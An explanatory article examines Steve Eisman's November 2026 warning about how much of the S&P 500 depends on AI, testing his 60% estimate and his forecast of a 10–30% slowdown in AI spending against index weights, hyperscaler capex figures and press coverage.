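# Steve Eisman's November 2026 warning about AI spending and the stock market

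## What Eisman said in November 2026

On 27 November 2026 the American investor Steve Eisman warned that anyone who owns a fund tracking the US stock market has made a large bet on artificial intelligence (AI). He estimated on his podcast that companies whose growth depends on AI probably account for at least 60% of the S&P 500, a list of about 500 large US companies that investors use as the standard measure of the market. He expected spending on AI to slow by 10% to 30%, and named OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, as companies to watch.

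The press soon published a stronger version of the warning. On 30 November the International Business Times UK, a news site, reported in a headline that AI spending could fall by 30% and set off a massive correction in share prices. On 2 December, in another episode, Eisman reportedly described a slowdown of 10% to 30% as the good outcome.

### Steve Eisman

Eisman made his name in the US housing crash. *Big Short legend Steve Eisman says everyone is buying the wrong AI stocks* (Tully, 2026) recounts how he recognised in 2006 and 2007 that a housing bubble was building. Lenders were issuing huge numbers of subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit, at "teaser" rates that started low and rose later. Eisman took short positions, which gain value when the price of an asset falls. He and his firm, FrontPoint Partners, a subsidiary of the bank Morgan Stanley, made large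 profits from the crash. Michael Lewis told the story in his 2010 bestseller *The Big Short*, and Steve Carell played Eisman, renamed Mark Baum, in the 2015 film.

The Information's article *Why Wall Street's Big, Bad Bears Aren't Ready to Bet Against AI* describes Eisman as a former fund manager and short seller who has become one of the more prominent critics of the AI boom. His main outlet is a podcast, *The Real Eisman Playbook*. He interviews guests in some episodes and reviews the week in the markets in others, which are titled The Weekly Wrap. His remarks of 27 November come from a Weekly Wrap episode.

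### How the index works, and what counts as a correction

Each company's weight in the S&P 500 is its share of the index's total market value, where market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares open to public trading. If both share prices rise by the same percentage, a company worth $4 trillion moves the index a hundred times as far as a company worth $40 billion. A group of companies whose share prices rise faster than the rest takes up a growing share of the index, without any fund manager deciding to buy more of it. Fortune (2025) put the ten biggest companies at 40% of the index's value in November 2025, and nine of the ten were technology companies.

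An index fund holds shares in these same proportions, which is why Eisman addressed his estimate to ordinary savers. In *'I Have Not Felt This Gut Punched Since 2008'*, Phillips (2026) applied the estimate to a hypothetical 63-year-old who retires with $800,000 in an S&P 500 fund. By that estimate, about $480,000 of the money depends on AI.

By market convention, a correction is a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak, and a bear market is a fall of at least 20%. "Massive" has no agreed size. If a group of shares makes up a fraction *w* of an index and loses a fraction *d* of its value while all other shares stay where they are, the index loses *w* × *d*. At a weight of 60%, AI shares would have to lose about 17% to put the index into a correction (0.10 ÷ 0.60) and about 33% to put it into a bear market. At a weight of 40%, the required losses would be 25% and 50%.

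If AI shares have a high weight in the market, a moderate drop in them would be enough for a correction, but their weight is no reason to expect that drop.

### Capex and the chain of payments

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on assets it will use for years. In the AI boom, these are mainly chips, data centres and power equipment. Accountants spread the cost of these assets over their useful lives, so capex reduces a company's cash immediately but its reported profit only gradually.

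In November 2025 Goldman Sachs estimated AI capex at $390 billion for that year and expected it to rise by 19% in 2026, according to Fortune. But in June 2026 Eisman told Tully that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had spent $80 billion on AI the year before and paid for it out of cash flow. He said it planned to spend $180 billion to $190 billion in 2026 and had raised $85 billion by selling stock.

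Households and businesses pay the AI labs, mainly OpenAI and Anthropic, for subscriptions and model use. The labs buy computing power from the hyperscalers, the companies that build and run the largest data centres, chiefly Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. The hyperscalers pay chipmakers, above all Nvidia, and the firms that construct the buildings and supply the power equipment. These last payments are capex, so when a hyperscaler cuts its capex, Nvidia and the builders lose sales straight away. Continuum Economics, in *AI Equities*, calls the labs' revenue the most critical element of the whole chain of payments, because a stall there would slow data centre construction.

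Actual payments are more complicated than this, because hyperscalers also sell AI services directly to customers, and some money goes from suppliers to their customers. Investors use the term circular financing when a supplier invests in or lends to a company that then buys the supplier's products. Fortune quoted a Morgan Stanley research note that described the ties among OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle, Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, as "increasingly circular".

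### The episode of 27 November

Eisman called the half-hour episode "Jensen's Back; AI Review". No transcript seems to be public. The fullest accounts come from the financial news site 24/7 Wall St., which published both Phillips's article and a short summary. Phillips quotes Eisman on some points and paraphrases him on others, while the summary only paraphrases him.

Eisman first discussed Nvidia, whose board had accepted the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and said publicly that it did not intend to bring him back. The board then reinstated him after consulting senior members of the government. "I have not felt this gut punched since 2008," the year of the bank bailouts, Eisman said. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Steve Eisman on Jensen Huang's Reinstatement and AI Market Risk* (2026), he argued that the directors had abandoned their duty under political pressure to protect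 the "AI trade", investors' large holdings of shares that gain from AI spending. Huang's return lifted share prices, but in Eisman's view it changed nothing fundamental.

Later in the episode, Eisman estimated the stock market's exposure to AI. He said that if you add up every company whose growth AI fuels, "you're probably at least at 60% of the S&P". 24/7 Wall St. reported this as "roughly 60%", although Eisman was guessing at a minimum. Two weeks earlier, *'65% of the S&P Is Basically AI'* (FitzGerald, 2026) had attributed a figure of 65% to him. The two figures are consistent because 60% was a minimum, but the five-point change in two weeks shows that he was giving a rough impression of the market.

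The breadth of the definition matters more than the five points. "Every company whose growth AI fuels" covers far more than the labs' direct suppliers. It can include an electrical equipment maker that sells transformers to data centres as well as to its older customers. Eisman counts such a company's whole market value, however little of its sales comes from AI.

Phillips reports, in one line of paraphrase, that Eisman expects AI spending to slow by 10% to 30%. The line doesn't specify what the percentages measure or when the slowdown would happen. A 30% cut in dollars would be much harsher than a 30% drop in the growth rate, after which spending could still be growing. The 24/7 Wall St. summary of the same episode omits the range and covers Nvidia, the 60% and the finances of the two labs, which suggests that the forecast was a smaller part of the episode than later coverage made it seem.

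On the labs Eisman was more emphatic. OpenAI and Anthropic both lose money, he noted, and much of the hyperscalers' revenue leans on them. If either stumbles badly enough, in 24/7 Wall St.'s account of his argument, the entire AI supply chain stops. He supported this with figures on how few companies stand behind the sales:

- Five customers owe 70% of Nvidia's receivables, the money due to it for products it has already delivered.
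- OpenAI accounts for more than half of Oracle's backlog of $600 billion. A backlog is revenue that customers have contracted to pay but that the company has not yet earned.

He singled out Oracle as the most exposed company in the group. The concern here is that a lab could fail, which would remove one of the buyers whose contracts support the chain's orders. A slowdown of 10% to 30% would shrink those orders but leave every company in the chain in business.

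### The headline of 30 November

Three days later, the International Business Times UK covered the remarks in *Steve Eisman Warns AI Spending Could Fall 30%* (Puri, 2026), the article that spread the idea of a 30% fall. The rest of its headline adds that such a fall could set off a "massive" correction in share prices.

The headline describes a more severe but less certain event than Phillips's account does. Phillips wrote that spending would "slow", which could mean that it still grows, but less quickly. The headline uses "fall", which rules that out, and gives only the upper end of Eisman's 10% to 30% range. It also uses "could", although Eisman expected a slowdown.

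The headline's largest addition is the causal link between a slowdown and a fall in share prices. Phillips's summary includes the slowdown but no fall in share prices. Puri also opens more mildly than the headline, writing that the market's heavy reliance on AI "could become a major vulnerability" if corporate spending slows. The headline goes further by giving both the event that exposes this vulnerability and the result.

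Eisman used the words "massive correction" three months earlier, when discussing a hypothetical failure of OpenAI. Benzinga's *Big Short Legend Steve Eisman Warns OpenAI Failure Could Trigger 'Immediate Recession'* (2026) reported his interview with the host David Lin on 31 August. He thought that if OpenAI failed the next day, the US economy would go into an immediate recession and "the market would have a massive correction". He stressed that he was not predicting the failure. Lange (2026) repeated the idea in November in *'Big Short' Investor Steve Eisman Says OpenAI's Collapse Could Trigger an Immediate Recession*.

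The headline combines the consequence from August with the number from November. It is impossible to tell whether Puri or an editor had the August interview in mind. Eisman had tied the massive correction to the sudden death of the most important buyer in the chain, but the headline ties it to a cut of less than a third.

Slower AI spending would not necessarily lower share prices, and neither Phillips's summary nor 24/7 Wall St.'s includes an argument from Eisman that it would. The headline's inference is still a natural one, because Eisman said in the same half hour that 60% of the index depends on AI and that AI spending will slow. Phillips's article also encourages the inference by following the spending forecast with the 47.5% loss that an S&P 500 fund suffered after the internet bubble.

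By the time Eisman spoke, the index had already fallen as much as 11.6% from its 6 October peak, which meets the usual definition of a correction. A 30% cut in AI spending had not caused that fall, so if the headline is a forecast, it must refer to a second fall or a much deeper one.

### The episode of 2 December

Eisman returned to the subject the following Wednesday in an episode about investing in 2027. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Steve Eisman* (2026), he argued that a 10% to 30% slowdown in the AI buildout would be good for share prices. He wanted the buildout to slow because he thought a measured slowdown would make a bust like the one that ended the dot-com boom less likely.

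The rest of the episode was gloomy. Eisman said that about 40% of the index is in roughly ten companies with ties to AI capex, so anyone who owns an index fund has an unhedged bet on that spending continuing. (Unhedged means the fund holds nothing that would gain if the bet failed. The summary's headline also calls the index a "leveraged" bet, but this is a looser use of the word, since an ordinary index fund does not borrow.) Inflation was 3.7%, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was raising interest rates. Households were saving less than four cents of every dollar and had little cushion if AI spending suddenly stopped. He also pointed to Nvidia's circular financing and the risk of moratoriums, or government bans on building new data centres. He called that risk binary, since a state either imposes a ban or does not.

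In the December account, the greater danger is that companies keep building at full speed until they have far more data centres than customers will pay for. A cut of 10% to 30% would partly deflate the boom before that point. In that account, 30% is the upper end of the range Eisman hopes for, whereas the headline presents it as the trigger of a crash.

At the end of October, Ma (2026) reported in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* that another Wall Street veteran also considered limits on the boom "healthy" for its durability and thought they could extend it. Sarah Bianchi, a Washington policy expert at the investment bank Evercore, had also given Eisman grounds for expecting something mild when she was a guest on his podcast. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia and Washington Risk* (2026), an account of the 30 November episode, she put the delay in building AI data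 centres at 10% to 20% and rejected figures of 60% to 80%. Her number resembles Eisman's, but it measures delay, and a hyperscaler that opens a data centre late still pays for most of it in a later year.

Eisman was "bullish" about a slowdown only in comparison with a bust, and an investor can prefer a slowdown while expecting to lose money in both. The summary includes no prediction from him that share prices would hold up through a slowdown. Two of his points are also in tension, because people whose savings are a wager on continued AI capex would not normally welcome a cut in it. The points are consistent only if the wager is that spending will last for years, not that it will keep growing at its present pace. Many share prices may well be based on growth at the present pace, and if so, even the slowdown Eisman wants would hurt shareholders.

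### The argument in steps

The warning, in the form in which the press repeated it, amounts to the following argument.

1. Companies whose growth depends on AI make up at least 60% of the index by market value.
2. AI capex will slow by 10% to 30%.
3. The spending depends on OpenAI and Anthropic, which both lose money, and serious trouble at either one would bring it to a stop.
4. A 30% fall in AI capex would lower the shares of the companies in premise 1 far enough to put the whole index into a correction.
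5. Such a fall in the market, together with the lost spending, would tip the US economy into recession or close to it.

Therefore a 30% fall in AI spending could set off a major correction and do serious damage to the economy.

Eisman asserted the first three premises on 27 November. The fourth comes from the headline. The fifth adapts his August remarks, which were about the failure of OpenAI rather than a cut in capex.

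The conclusion depends on premise 4, because without it someone could accept that AI dominates the index and that spending will slow, and still expect share prices to rise. Premise 3 gives a separate route to a correction, in which a lab fails and AI spending drops by far more than 30%. That route needs neither premise 2 nor premise 4, and it is the one Eisman described when he spoke of a massive correction. His remarks of 2 December are in tension with premise 4 but do not refute it, because a slowdown could take 10% off the index in the year it happens and still prevent a much deeper fall later.

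## How much of the US stock index depends on AI

Eisman doesn't seem to have published the list behind his 60%, but the index's sector weights show roughly what it must contain. Information technology, the largest of the 11 sectors, made up 36.71% of the index in the week to 20 November, according to *Beneath the Index* (2026), from the market newsletter Der Stieg. The sector includes Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple and Oracle, but not Amazon, Alphabet or Meta. A Bloomberg analysis from early November put those three and the carmaker Tesla at about 15% together, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026). The whole technology sector and these four companies add up to about 52% of the index.

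The other eight points must come from companies less obviously tied to AI. FitzGerald reports that Eisman also counts the utilities that supply data centres, the industrial companies that build them and the banks that finance them. Utilities, industrials and financials made up about 24% of the index in March, according to *S&P 500 Companies By Sector* (2026). Counting a third of that group would bring the total to 60%, and counting a little over half would bring it to 65%. These totals include the whole technology sector, even Apple, which is about 8% of the index. Without Apple, Eisman would need to count two thirds of the group to reach 60%.

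He also said that only consumer staples and health care, 14% of the index by his count, are outside the AI trade. Taken literally, that would put AI exposure at 86%. His 65% figure and those two sectors leave about a fifth of the index unaccounted for.

Share prices this autumn give some support to his choice of sectors. Between 3 August and 20 November, the index fell 9.1%, while health care rose 9.2% and consumer staples 8.6%, according to *US SECTORS CALL* (Yardeni, 2026). Industrials fell 14.7%, almost as much as technology's 15.2%, so investors seem to treat many builders and equipment makers as AI shares. The evidence is weaker for utilities. In the week to 20 November, when the index lost 8.61%, they fell only 3.05%, according to Der Stieg, but utilities fall less than the index in most market falls.

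### Three definitions

The most detailed public count is Hoffman's *The $42 Trillion AI Economy* (2026), from BestBrokers, a website that compares stockbrokers. Hoffman sorted all 503 share listings in the index by their role in AI as of July. His categories give narrow, middle and wide totals, but AI shares have fallen a long way since then.

Hoffman found 28 chipmakers and equipment suppliers in the index, making up 18.14% of its weight. Compare the Cloud's *S&P 500 analysis* includes Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron, AMD and Intel among them. By 20 November the index's semiconductor shares had lost 28.1% in the month, Yardeni reports, while the whole index had lost roughly a tenth. That difference would reduce the group's weight by about a fifth. Chip shares then recovered some ground, and a fair estimate of the group's weight at the end of November is 15% to 16%.

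This total depends mainly on Nvidia. Dividing the index points Nvidia added or subtracted each week by the percentage move in its share price gives it a weight of about 7.1% on 13 November, 6.0% a week later and 6.9% on 27 November, after a week in which Der Stieg reported a gain of 19.88%.

**Adding the hyperscalers** brings the total to about a third of the index at the end of November. In July it was 35.3%, including 17.18% for Hoffman's cloud and model providers, chiefly Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Alphabet and Meta have probably lost weight since, because their sector, communication services, fell 19.7% between 3 August and 20 November. Microsoft's weight rose from 4.59% on 7 May, according to *S&P 500 Companies By Weight* (2026), to about 6.3% on 20 November, by the same calculation as for Nvidia.

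**Hoffman's full count adds the other companies that AI demand lifts.** It comes to 218 companies and 62.04% of the index. About 12 percentage points of the increase come from 24 other companies in his core group, which covers AI software and security firms. The remaining 15 come from 160 companies outside that group: 58 in energy and power, 60 that build, equip or run data centres, and 42 that he calls adopters, for which AI has become a defining capability.

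The wide total depends more on the rule for inclusion than on any single company. Hoffman counts a company if AI has become materially important to its business model, its long-term growth or its "investment thesis", meaning the reasons investors give for buying the shares. A company can therefore qualify because investors think of it as an AI company, even if it sells little to data centres. He also counts AI software firms as exposed without separating those that a slump in AI would hurt from those it would help. A slump could help some older software companies, which stand to lose customers to AI.

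Most of the value in Hoffman's full count is in technology and communication services, which both fell at least 15% between 3 August and 20 November. If the whole group fell 15%, its weight dropped from 62% to about 58%, before the following week's rebound. So even this generous count was probably slightly below 60% when Eisman said "at least" 60%.

### Published estimates

The large banks get lower figures because they use shorter lists of stocks. JPMorgan's list has 30, according to Benzinga's *The S&P 500 Is More Concentrated Than The Nifty Fifty* (2025). Suresh (2026), in *AI Trade Risk*, reports a Goldman Sachs figure of nearly 45%, up from about 25% in 2022. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, applied a classification by Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan to October's prices. The classification includes 29 companies that work directly on AI, eight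 utilities and four makers of capital equipment.

| Estimate | Date | What it counts | Share of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| BestBrokers | July 2024 | 38 companies that develop AI or supply those that do | 49.4% |
| JPMorgan, in Benzinga | December 2025 | 30 AI-linked shares | about 44% |
| Goldman Sachs, in Suresh | April 2026 | AI-linked shares | nearly 45% |
| Hoffman, for BestBrokers | July 2026 | 218 companies in eight categories | 62.0% |
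| Bianco | October 2026 | 41 companies | 48.7% |
| Eisman, in FitzGerald and Phillips | November 2026 | every company whose growth AI fuels | 65%, then at least 60% |

The increase between the two BestBrokers figures, from 49% to 62% in two years, comes from the new categories. BestBrokers' *The AI Hype* (2024) counted only 38 companies, most of them close to the technology itself. The nearest equivalent in 2026, Hoffman's core group of 58 companies, made up about 47% of the index. Goldman's figures are better evidence that dependence on AI has grown, and most of that growth came after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

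Bianco notes that his 49% is higher than the peak of every earlier boom in a Bank of America chart except nineteenth-century railways. However, he replaced the chart's current figure with one based on his own list of 41 companies and kept its historical figures, which biases the comparison toward making today's boom look large.

Neither S&P, which runs the index, nor any central bank seems to publish its own figure for AI's share of the index. S&P Global (2026) tracks 58 US companies in an AI monitor, but the ten largest make up 78% of the monitor's weight, so adding more small companies to a list like this changes the total very little.

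Eisman's other figure, about 40% of the index in roughly ten companies, is much better supported than his 60%. It matches the share of the ten biggest companies, a concentration not seen since the 1960s, according to Fortune (2026). Five of them, Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, already made up 30% in May. But a company can be among the ten biggest without depending much on AI. Without Apple, the 40% falls to about 32%, close to the total for chipmakers and hyperscalers.

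### Value, revenue, profit and growth

All of these figures are shares of market value, which reflects what investors expect a company to earn many years from now. Shares of revenue, current profit or profit growth would differ, and commentators often treat these measures as interchangeable.

Revenue is the hardest to measure, because few companies report AI sales separately. The closest figures are for cloud divisions, whose revenue includes ordinary storage and computing. In the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.7 billion, and Amazon's AWS revenue rose 39% to $46 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CNA Says S&P 500 Information Technology Sector Fell 6.8% in October* (2026). Adding up AI revenue across the index would also count some money twice, since a dollar that Anthropic pays a cloud company may go on to Nvidia.

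The 20 largest companies made up 50.8% of the index's market value at the end of October 2025 but a much smaller share of its earnings, according to a report by SIFMA, a securities industry trade group, cited in Benzinga's *These 20 Stocks Now Make Up Half Of The S&P 500* (2025). As a group, they therefore have a higher earnings multiple, which is the share price divided by yearly profit per share. If a group has half the index's value and a third of its profit, investors pay twice as much for each dollar of its profit as for a dollar earned elsewhere in the index. That premium depends on future growth, so it is the part of the price most at risk if growth disappoints.

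AI's share of profit growth is the largest of the four. Alex Altmann, a strategist at Barclays, estimated in late October that the AI "ecosystem" would supply 75% of the index's earnings growth in 2027, and that about two-thirds would come from semiconductors. Rijo (2026), in *AI to supply 75% of S&P 500 earnings growth next year, Barclays*, took the figures from a podcast. It isn't clear whether the two-thirds refers to all the growth or only to the AI part, in which case semiconductors would supply half of the total. Barclays was one of the 22 banks underwriting Anthropic's sale of shares, though Altmann did not discuss the company.

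AI companies can supply 75% of the growth in profits while earning a much smaller share of total profits. Suppose the companies in the index earn $100 this year, $35 of it at AI companies, and analysts expect $110 next year. If AI supplies 75% of the increase, AI profits rise by $7.50, or 21%, and all other profits by $2.50, or about 4%. AI companies would still earn only 39% of the total. If AI profits did not grow, the index's profits would still rise, but by a disappointing 2.5% instead of 10%.

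Goldman's estimate for 2026 is much lower, with AI infrastructure investment supplying about 40% of earnings growth, according to the website CryptoRank. The two banks' estimates may be compatible, because they cover different years and "infrastructure investment" is narrower than an "ecosystem". Barclays' figure matters for Eisman's argument mainly because so much of the growth would come from chipmakers, whose profits depend directly on capex.

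### Companies with other businesses

Several of the largest companies on these lists would keep most of their current profits if AI demand collapsed. Alphabet and Meta earn mainly from advertising, Microsoft earns mainly from software, and Apple sells phones and spends comparatively little on AI. Sohn (2026) points out in *How the AI Giants Made the Stock Market Look Weaker Than It Was* that lenders accept lower interest rates from Microsoft and Alphabet because their older businesses can pay the interest if AI customers come later than expected.

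Shareholders are in a different position, because AI has already lifted Alphabet's share price. The company contributed 1.27 percentage points of the index's 5.7% gain in the early part of 2026, more than any other company. *The 15 Stocks Driving the S&P 500's Gain in 2026* (2026) credits demand for Google Cloud, progress with the Gemini AI model, and Alphabet's custom AI chips. Shareholders could lose that gain in a slump, even though the advertising business would survive.

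The week to 20 November, when investors were openly doubting the AI boom, is a rough test of each company's exposure to AI. According to Der Stieg's figures, Nvidia fell 22.92%; Microsoft fell 7.51%, slightly less than the index; and Apple fell 3.85%, less than half as much as the index. Nvidia's fall overstates its sensitivity to AI spending, because its chief executive had just left. Even so, it makes little sense to treat a dollar of Apple stock as the same exposure to AI as a dollar of Nvidia stock.

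Amazon is harder to classify. It has a huge retail business, but its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) was negative $42.4 billion over the 12 months to September, partly because of its purchases of property and equipment. A cut in AI spending would bring that cash back quickly, but it would also suggest that the data centres Amazon has already built will earn less than investors hoped.

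One way to allow for all this is to count only the part of each company's value that depends on AI. Nobody can observe that part, so this estimate assumes it is all of the chip and hardware companies' value, half of the hyperscalers' and a quarter of the value of everyone else in the wide definition. With index weights of about 16%, 17% and 26%, the total is 31% of the index (16 + 8.5 + 6.5). If three quarters of the hyperscalers' value depends on AI, the total is 35%. Eisman's 60% may be a fair estimate of the share of the index made up of companies that AI affects, but it is about twice the share of value that depends on AI under these assumptions.

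### What an index fund holds

A defensible range for AI exposure is a third to a half of the index. The lower end covers the chipmakers and hyperscalers, and the upper end fits the lists of Goldman, JPMorgan and Bianco. Sixty percent is possible as an upper limit, but not as the minimum Eisman suggested. For the retiree with $800,000 in Phillips's example, roughly $270,000 to $400,000 depends on AI, instead of $480,000.

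That is still a large bet for a fund that many people buy to avoid large bets. Professional managers have made much the same bet. Bloomberg reviewed more than 70 pension funds and found that about 44% of their share investments, worth $610 billion, were in technology companies, 凤凰网 reports. By mid-November AI shares had lost $6 trillion in value, and pension funds and bond managers were examining the extent of their own exposure, according to International Business Times' *AI Stocks Lose $6 Trillion. Pension Funds Face Hidden Exposure Risks* (2026).

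The simplest alternative is an equal-weighted fund, which puts about 20 cents of every $100 into each company and rebalances every quarter. How much this reduces exposure to AI depends on which definition of exposure is right. Hoffman's 34 chipmakers and cloud providers would make up about 7% of such a fund, compared with 35% of the standard index in July. But his full list includes 43% of the companies, so exposure by this wider definition would fall only from 62% to 43%. Some of the money that equal weighting moves out of Nvidia and Microsoft goes into the utilities and equipment makers that supply them.

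This autumn's results fit both halves of that calculation. In October the standard index fell about 1% while the equal-weighted version gained about 5%, the widest gap since April 2009, according to Sohn. Investors were selling AI shares and buying others. In the week to 20 November they sold almost everything, and all 11 sectors fell. The standard index lost 8.61% and the equal-weighted one 6.58%, so an investor who had switched to the latter avoided only about a quarter of the loss. The standard index without its technology sector lost almost the same, 6.61%.

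Equal weighting also has a drawback, because investors who use it miss part of the gains when the largest companies lead. On 21 October, the S&P 500 was near record levels, but its median stock was still about 15% below its own peak, EconoTimes reported in *The S&P 500's Median Stock Stays 15% Below Its Peak* (2026).

Bonds are the traditional protection, and a common mix is 60% shares and 40% bonds. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, told Eisman in July that this mix may no longer diversify, because the hyperscalers that dominate the share market are also borrowing heavily in the bond market. Webull's *'Big Short' Investor Steve Eisman Says AI Has 'No Moats'* puts new investment-grade debt for 2026 at $700 billion, which looks too high. Bloomberg counted $296 billion from technology companies by 12 October, although its definition may leave out some hyperscalers.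 Eisman took up Slok's point the same month. He put AI at 15% of existing corporate debt and half of new corporate debt in 2026, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *大空头：美国把一切押在AI上，承受不了失败*.

If 15% of the bonds are tied to AI, they add 6 points of AI exposure to the whole portfolio (40% × 15%), and the shares add 20 to 30. The total of 26% to 36% is well below that of a pure index fund, so the mix is not "a single trade". The bond exposure is also safer than the share exposure, since bondholders can be paid in full while shareholders earn almost nothing. Oracle is the exception among the large borrowers. S&P cut its credit rating to the lowest investment grade in July, and by October insuring $100 of its debt cost about $3 a year, Sohn reports.

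The type of bond matters more than the 60/40 split. A corporate bond fund has some AI exposure, while US government bonds have none directly. Long-term government bonds can still fall along with shares when inflation pushes up interest rates, as it was doing in late 2026. FitzGerald reports that Eisman recommends short-term Treasuries for money an investor cannot afford to lose. This government debt matures too soon for a rise in rates to lower its price much.

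## What a 30% fall in AI spending would mean

The forecast slowdown of 10% to 30% can be measured against the July to September results that four of the five hyperscalers reported in October. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally on the blog Platformonomics, puts the four companies' combined capex at just over $210 billion, 22% higher than in the previous quarter and 84% higher than a year earlier. (This is not the FitzGerald who reported Eisman's 65%.)

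| Company | Capex, July–September 2026 | Guidance for 2026 | Guidance for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion | "meaningfully more" |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | "increase significantly" |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion | no figure |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | no figure |
| Total | $210.2 billion | $720–740 billion | |

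Oracle's capex was $28.5 billion in its latest quarter, which ended in August, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). At that pace, it would total $114 billion over a full year.

The figures for Amazon and Microsoft include finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat as purchases. In cash alone, Amazon spent $75.9 billion (鲍, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, 2026) and Microsoft spent $39.4 billion (格隆汇, *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩*, 2026). Press reports use both measures, so two correct articles can give figures that differ by several billion dollars.

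The four companies' spending guidance for 2026 rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July. In October the top of the range fell by $5 billion. They had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, about the same as in the third. Alphabet and Meta would both have to increase spending a lot to meet their guidance, so the levelling-off implied by the guidance comes from Amazon, which has only about $45 billion of its $220 billion left and may well exceed that total.

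For 2027, Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. In September, Morgan Stanley forecast $1.2 trillion for worldwide cloud capex, which covers more companies, according to a headline accompanying 陆's *微软最新财报出炉* (2026).

### How much of it is for AI

Each of these totals includes some spending on things other than AI. D'Innocenzio (2026) notes in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots and satellites. Its cloud division, AWS, made up about 65% of the latest quarter's capex. Alphabet said the "vast majority" of its capex went to technical infrastructure that supports its AI investments. If AI accounts for 65% of capex at Amazon and 90% at the other three, which is a guess, the AI part of this year's total is about $600 billion, or 82%. The 65% counts all of AWS's spending as AI, though some of it is for ordinary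 storage and computing. On these assumptions, a 30% cut confined to AI would lower total capex by about 25%.

Adding up the four companies' capex involves little double counting, but including the neoclouds' capex would count some spending twice. Microsoft rents computing capacity from other firms, and its capex evidently includes some of that capacity, because late deliveries of it lowered the total last quarter. The same chips may therefore appear in both Microsoft's capex and that of the neocloud that bought them.

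The totals also leave out some spending. Meta owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion, and it will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. The other investors' share, about $33 billion, is AI spending that exists because of Meta but isn't included in any hyperscaler's capex.

The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, 凤凰网 reports. That averages about 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than the country spent on building the railways, the electricity grid or the internet.

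His estimate requires spending to keep rising for years. Ten trillion dollars over seven years is $1.4 trillion a year, about twice what the four companies will spend in 2026. If they kept spending at this year's rate through 2032, their total would be only about $5 trillion. The comparison is rough, because his estimate includes every company but only one country.

### Four readings of "30%"

Suppose companies spend 100 this year and plan to spend 140 next year, a rise of 40%.

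- If the level of spending falls by 30%, they spend 70.
- If spending comes in 30% below plan, they spend 98, almost the same as this year.
- If growth is 30 percentage points lower, it is 10% instead of 40%, and they spend 110.
- If growth is three-tenths smaller, it is 28%, and they spend 128.

With actual totals, if 2026 spending is $730 billion, the midpoint of the four companies' guidance, and the plan for 2027 is Fitzgerald's $1 trillion, planned growth is 37%.

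| Reading | 2027 capex at 10% | 2027 capex at 30% | Change from 2026 at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in level | $657 billion | $511 billion | −30% |
| Below plan | $900 billion | $700 billion | −4% |
| Growth lower by percentage points | $927 billion | $781 billion | +7% |
| Growth reduced by a fraction | $973 billion | $919 billion | +26% |

The harshest and mildest readings of 30% are about $400 billion apart, more than half of this year's spending.

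Annual totals also understate the effect on suppliers. Spending rose so fast during 2026 that the third quarter's pace is equivalent to $841 billion a year. Capex of $781 billion in 2027 would be 7% more than in 2026, but the average quarter would be 7% below the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia's orders could therefore shrink in a year when total AI spending grew. If annual capex fell 30% from its 2026 level, the average quarter in 2027 would be 39% below the third quarter of 2026.

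The word "slow" in the account of Eisman's forecast suggests one of the last two rows. But capex is the speed of the buildout, so a 30% slowdown can also mean that capex falls by 30%, just as a car that slows by 30% goes from 100 kilometres an hour to 70. This is the reading in the International Business Times headline.

The 30% fall is best read as a shortfall against planned spending. On 2 December Eisman compared a measured slowdown with a buildout that continues at full speed, and "full speed" most naturally means what the companies intend to spend. Bianchi's estimate of delays also compares construction with its schedule. On this reading, Eisman's range runs from $900 billion, which is 23% more than this year, to $700 billion, which is 4% less, so spending would drop below this year's level only at the very bottom of the range.

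### What companies can cut quickly

Chips are the easiest large item to cut, because a company buys them continually and can make its next order smaller. They also account for most of the spending. 陆 reports that about three quarters of Microsoft's capex last quarter went to short-lived assets, mainly processors. Of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure, 65% went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centres.

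A company that wants to cut spending quickly without abandoning buildings must therefore cut equipment by a much larger percentage than its total. To lower total spending by 30%, Microsoft would have to buy 40% less equipment (30 ÷ 75), and Alphabet would have to buy 46% less. Chip suppliers would bear most of the cut, and construction firms would be affected later.

Orders that companies have already placed are harder to cancel. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, mainly leases that had not yet begun. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, puts the total at $1.08 trillion and says the commitments run past 2031. That is more than five years of capex at the 2026 rate, though some of it covers energy and inventory, which are not capex. The part due in 2027 limits how much Alphabet could cut its spending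 that year.

Leases and power contracts are similar, because a company that has signed one usually owes the money whether or not it installs any chips. Half-finished data centres earn nothing, so a company short of cash would probably finish the ones close to opening, leave some of them partly empty, and cancel projects for which it has only land and permits.

Suppliers have made commitments too. According to Lange, Nvidia had promised to buy $279 billion of supplies as of its second-quarter results, nearly three times that quarter's revenue. It would owe much of that money even if its customers ordered less, so it has a strong reason to hold them to their orders.

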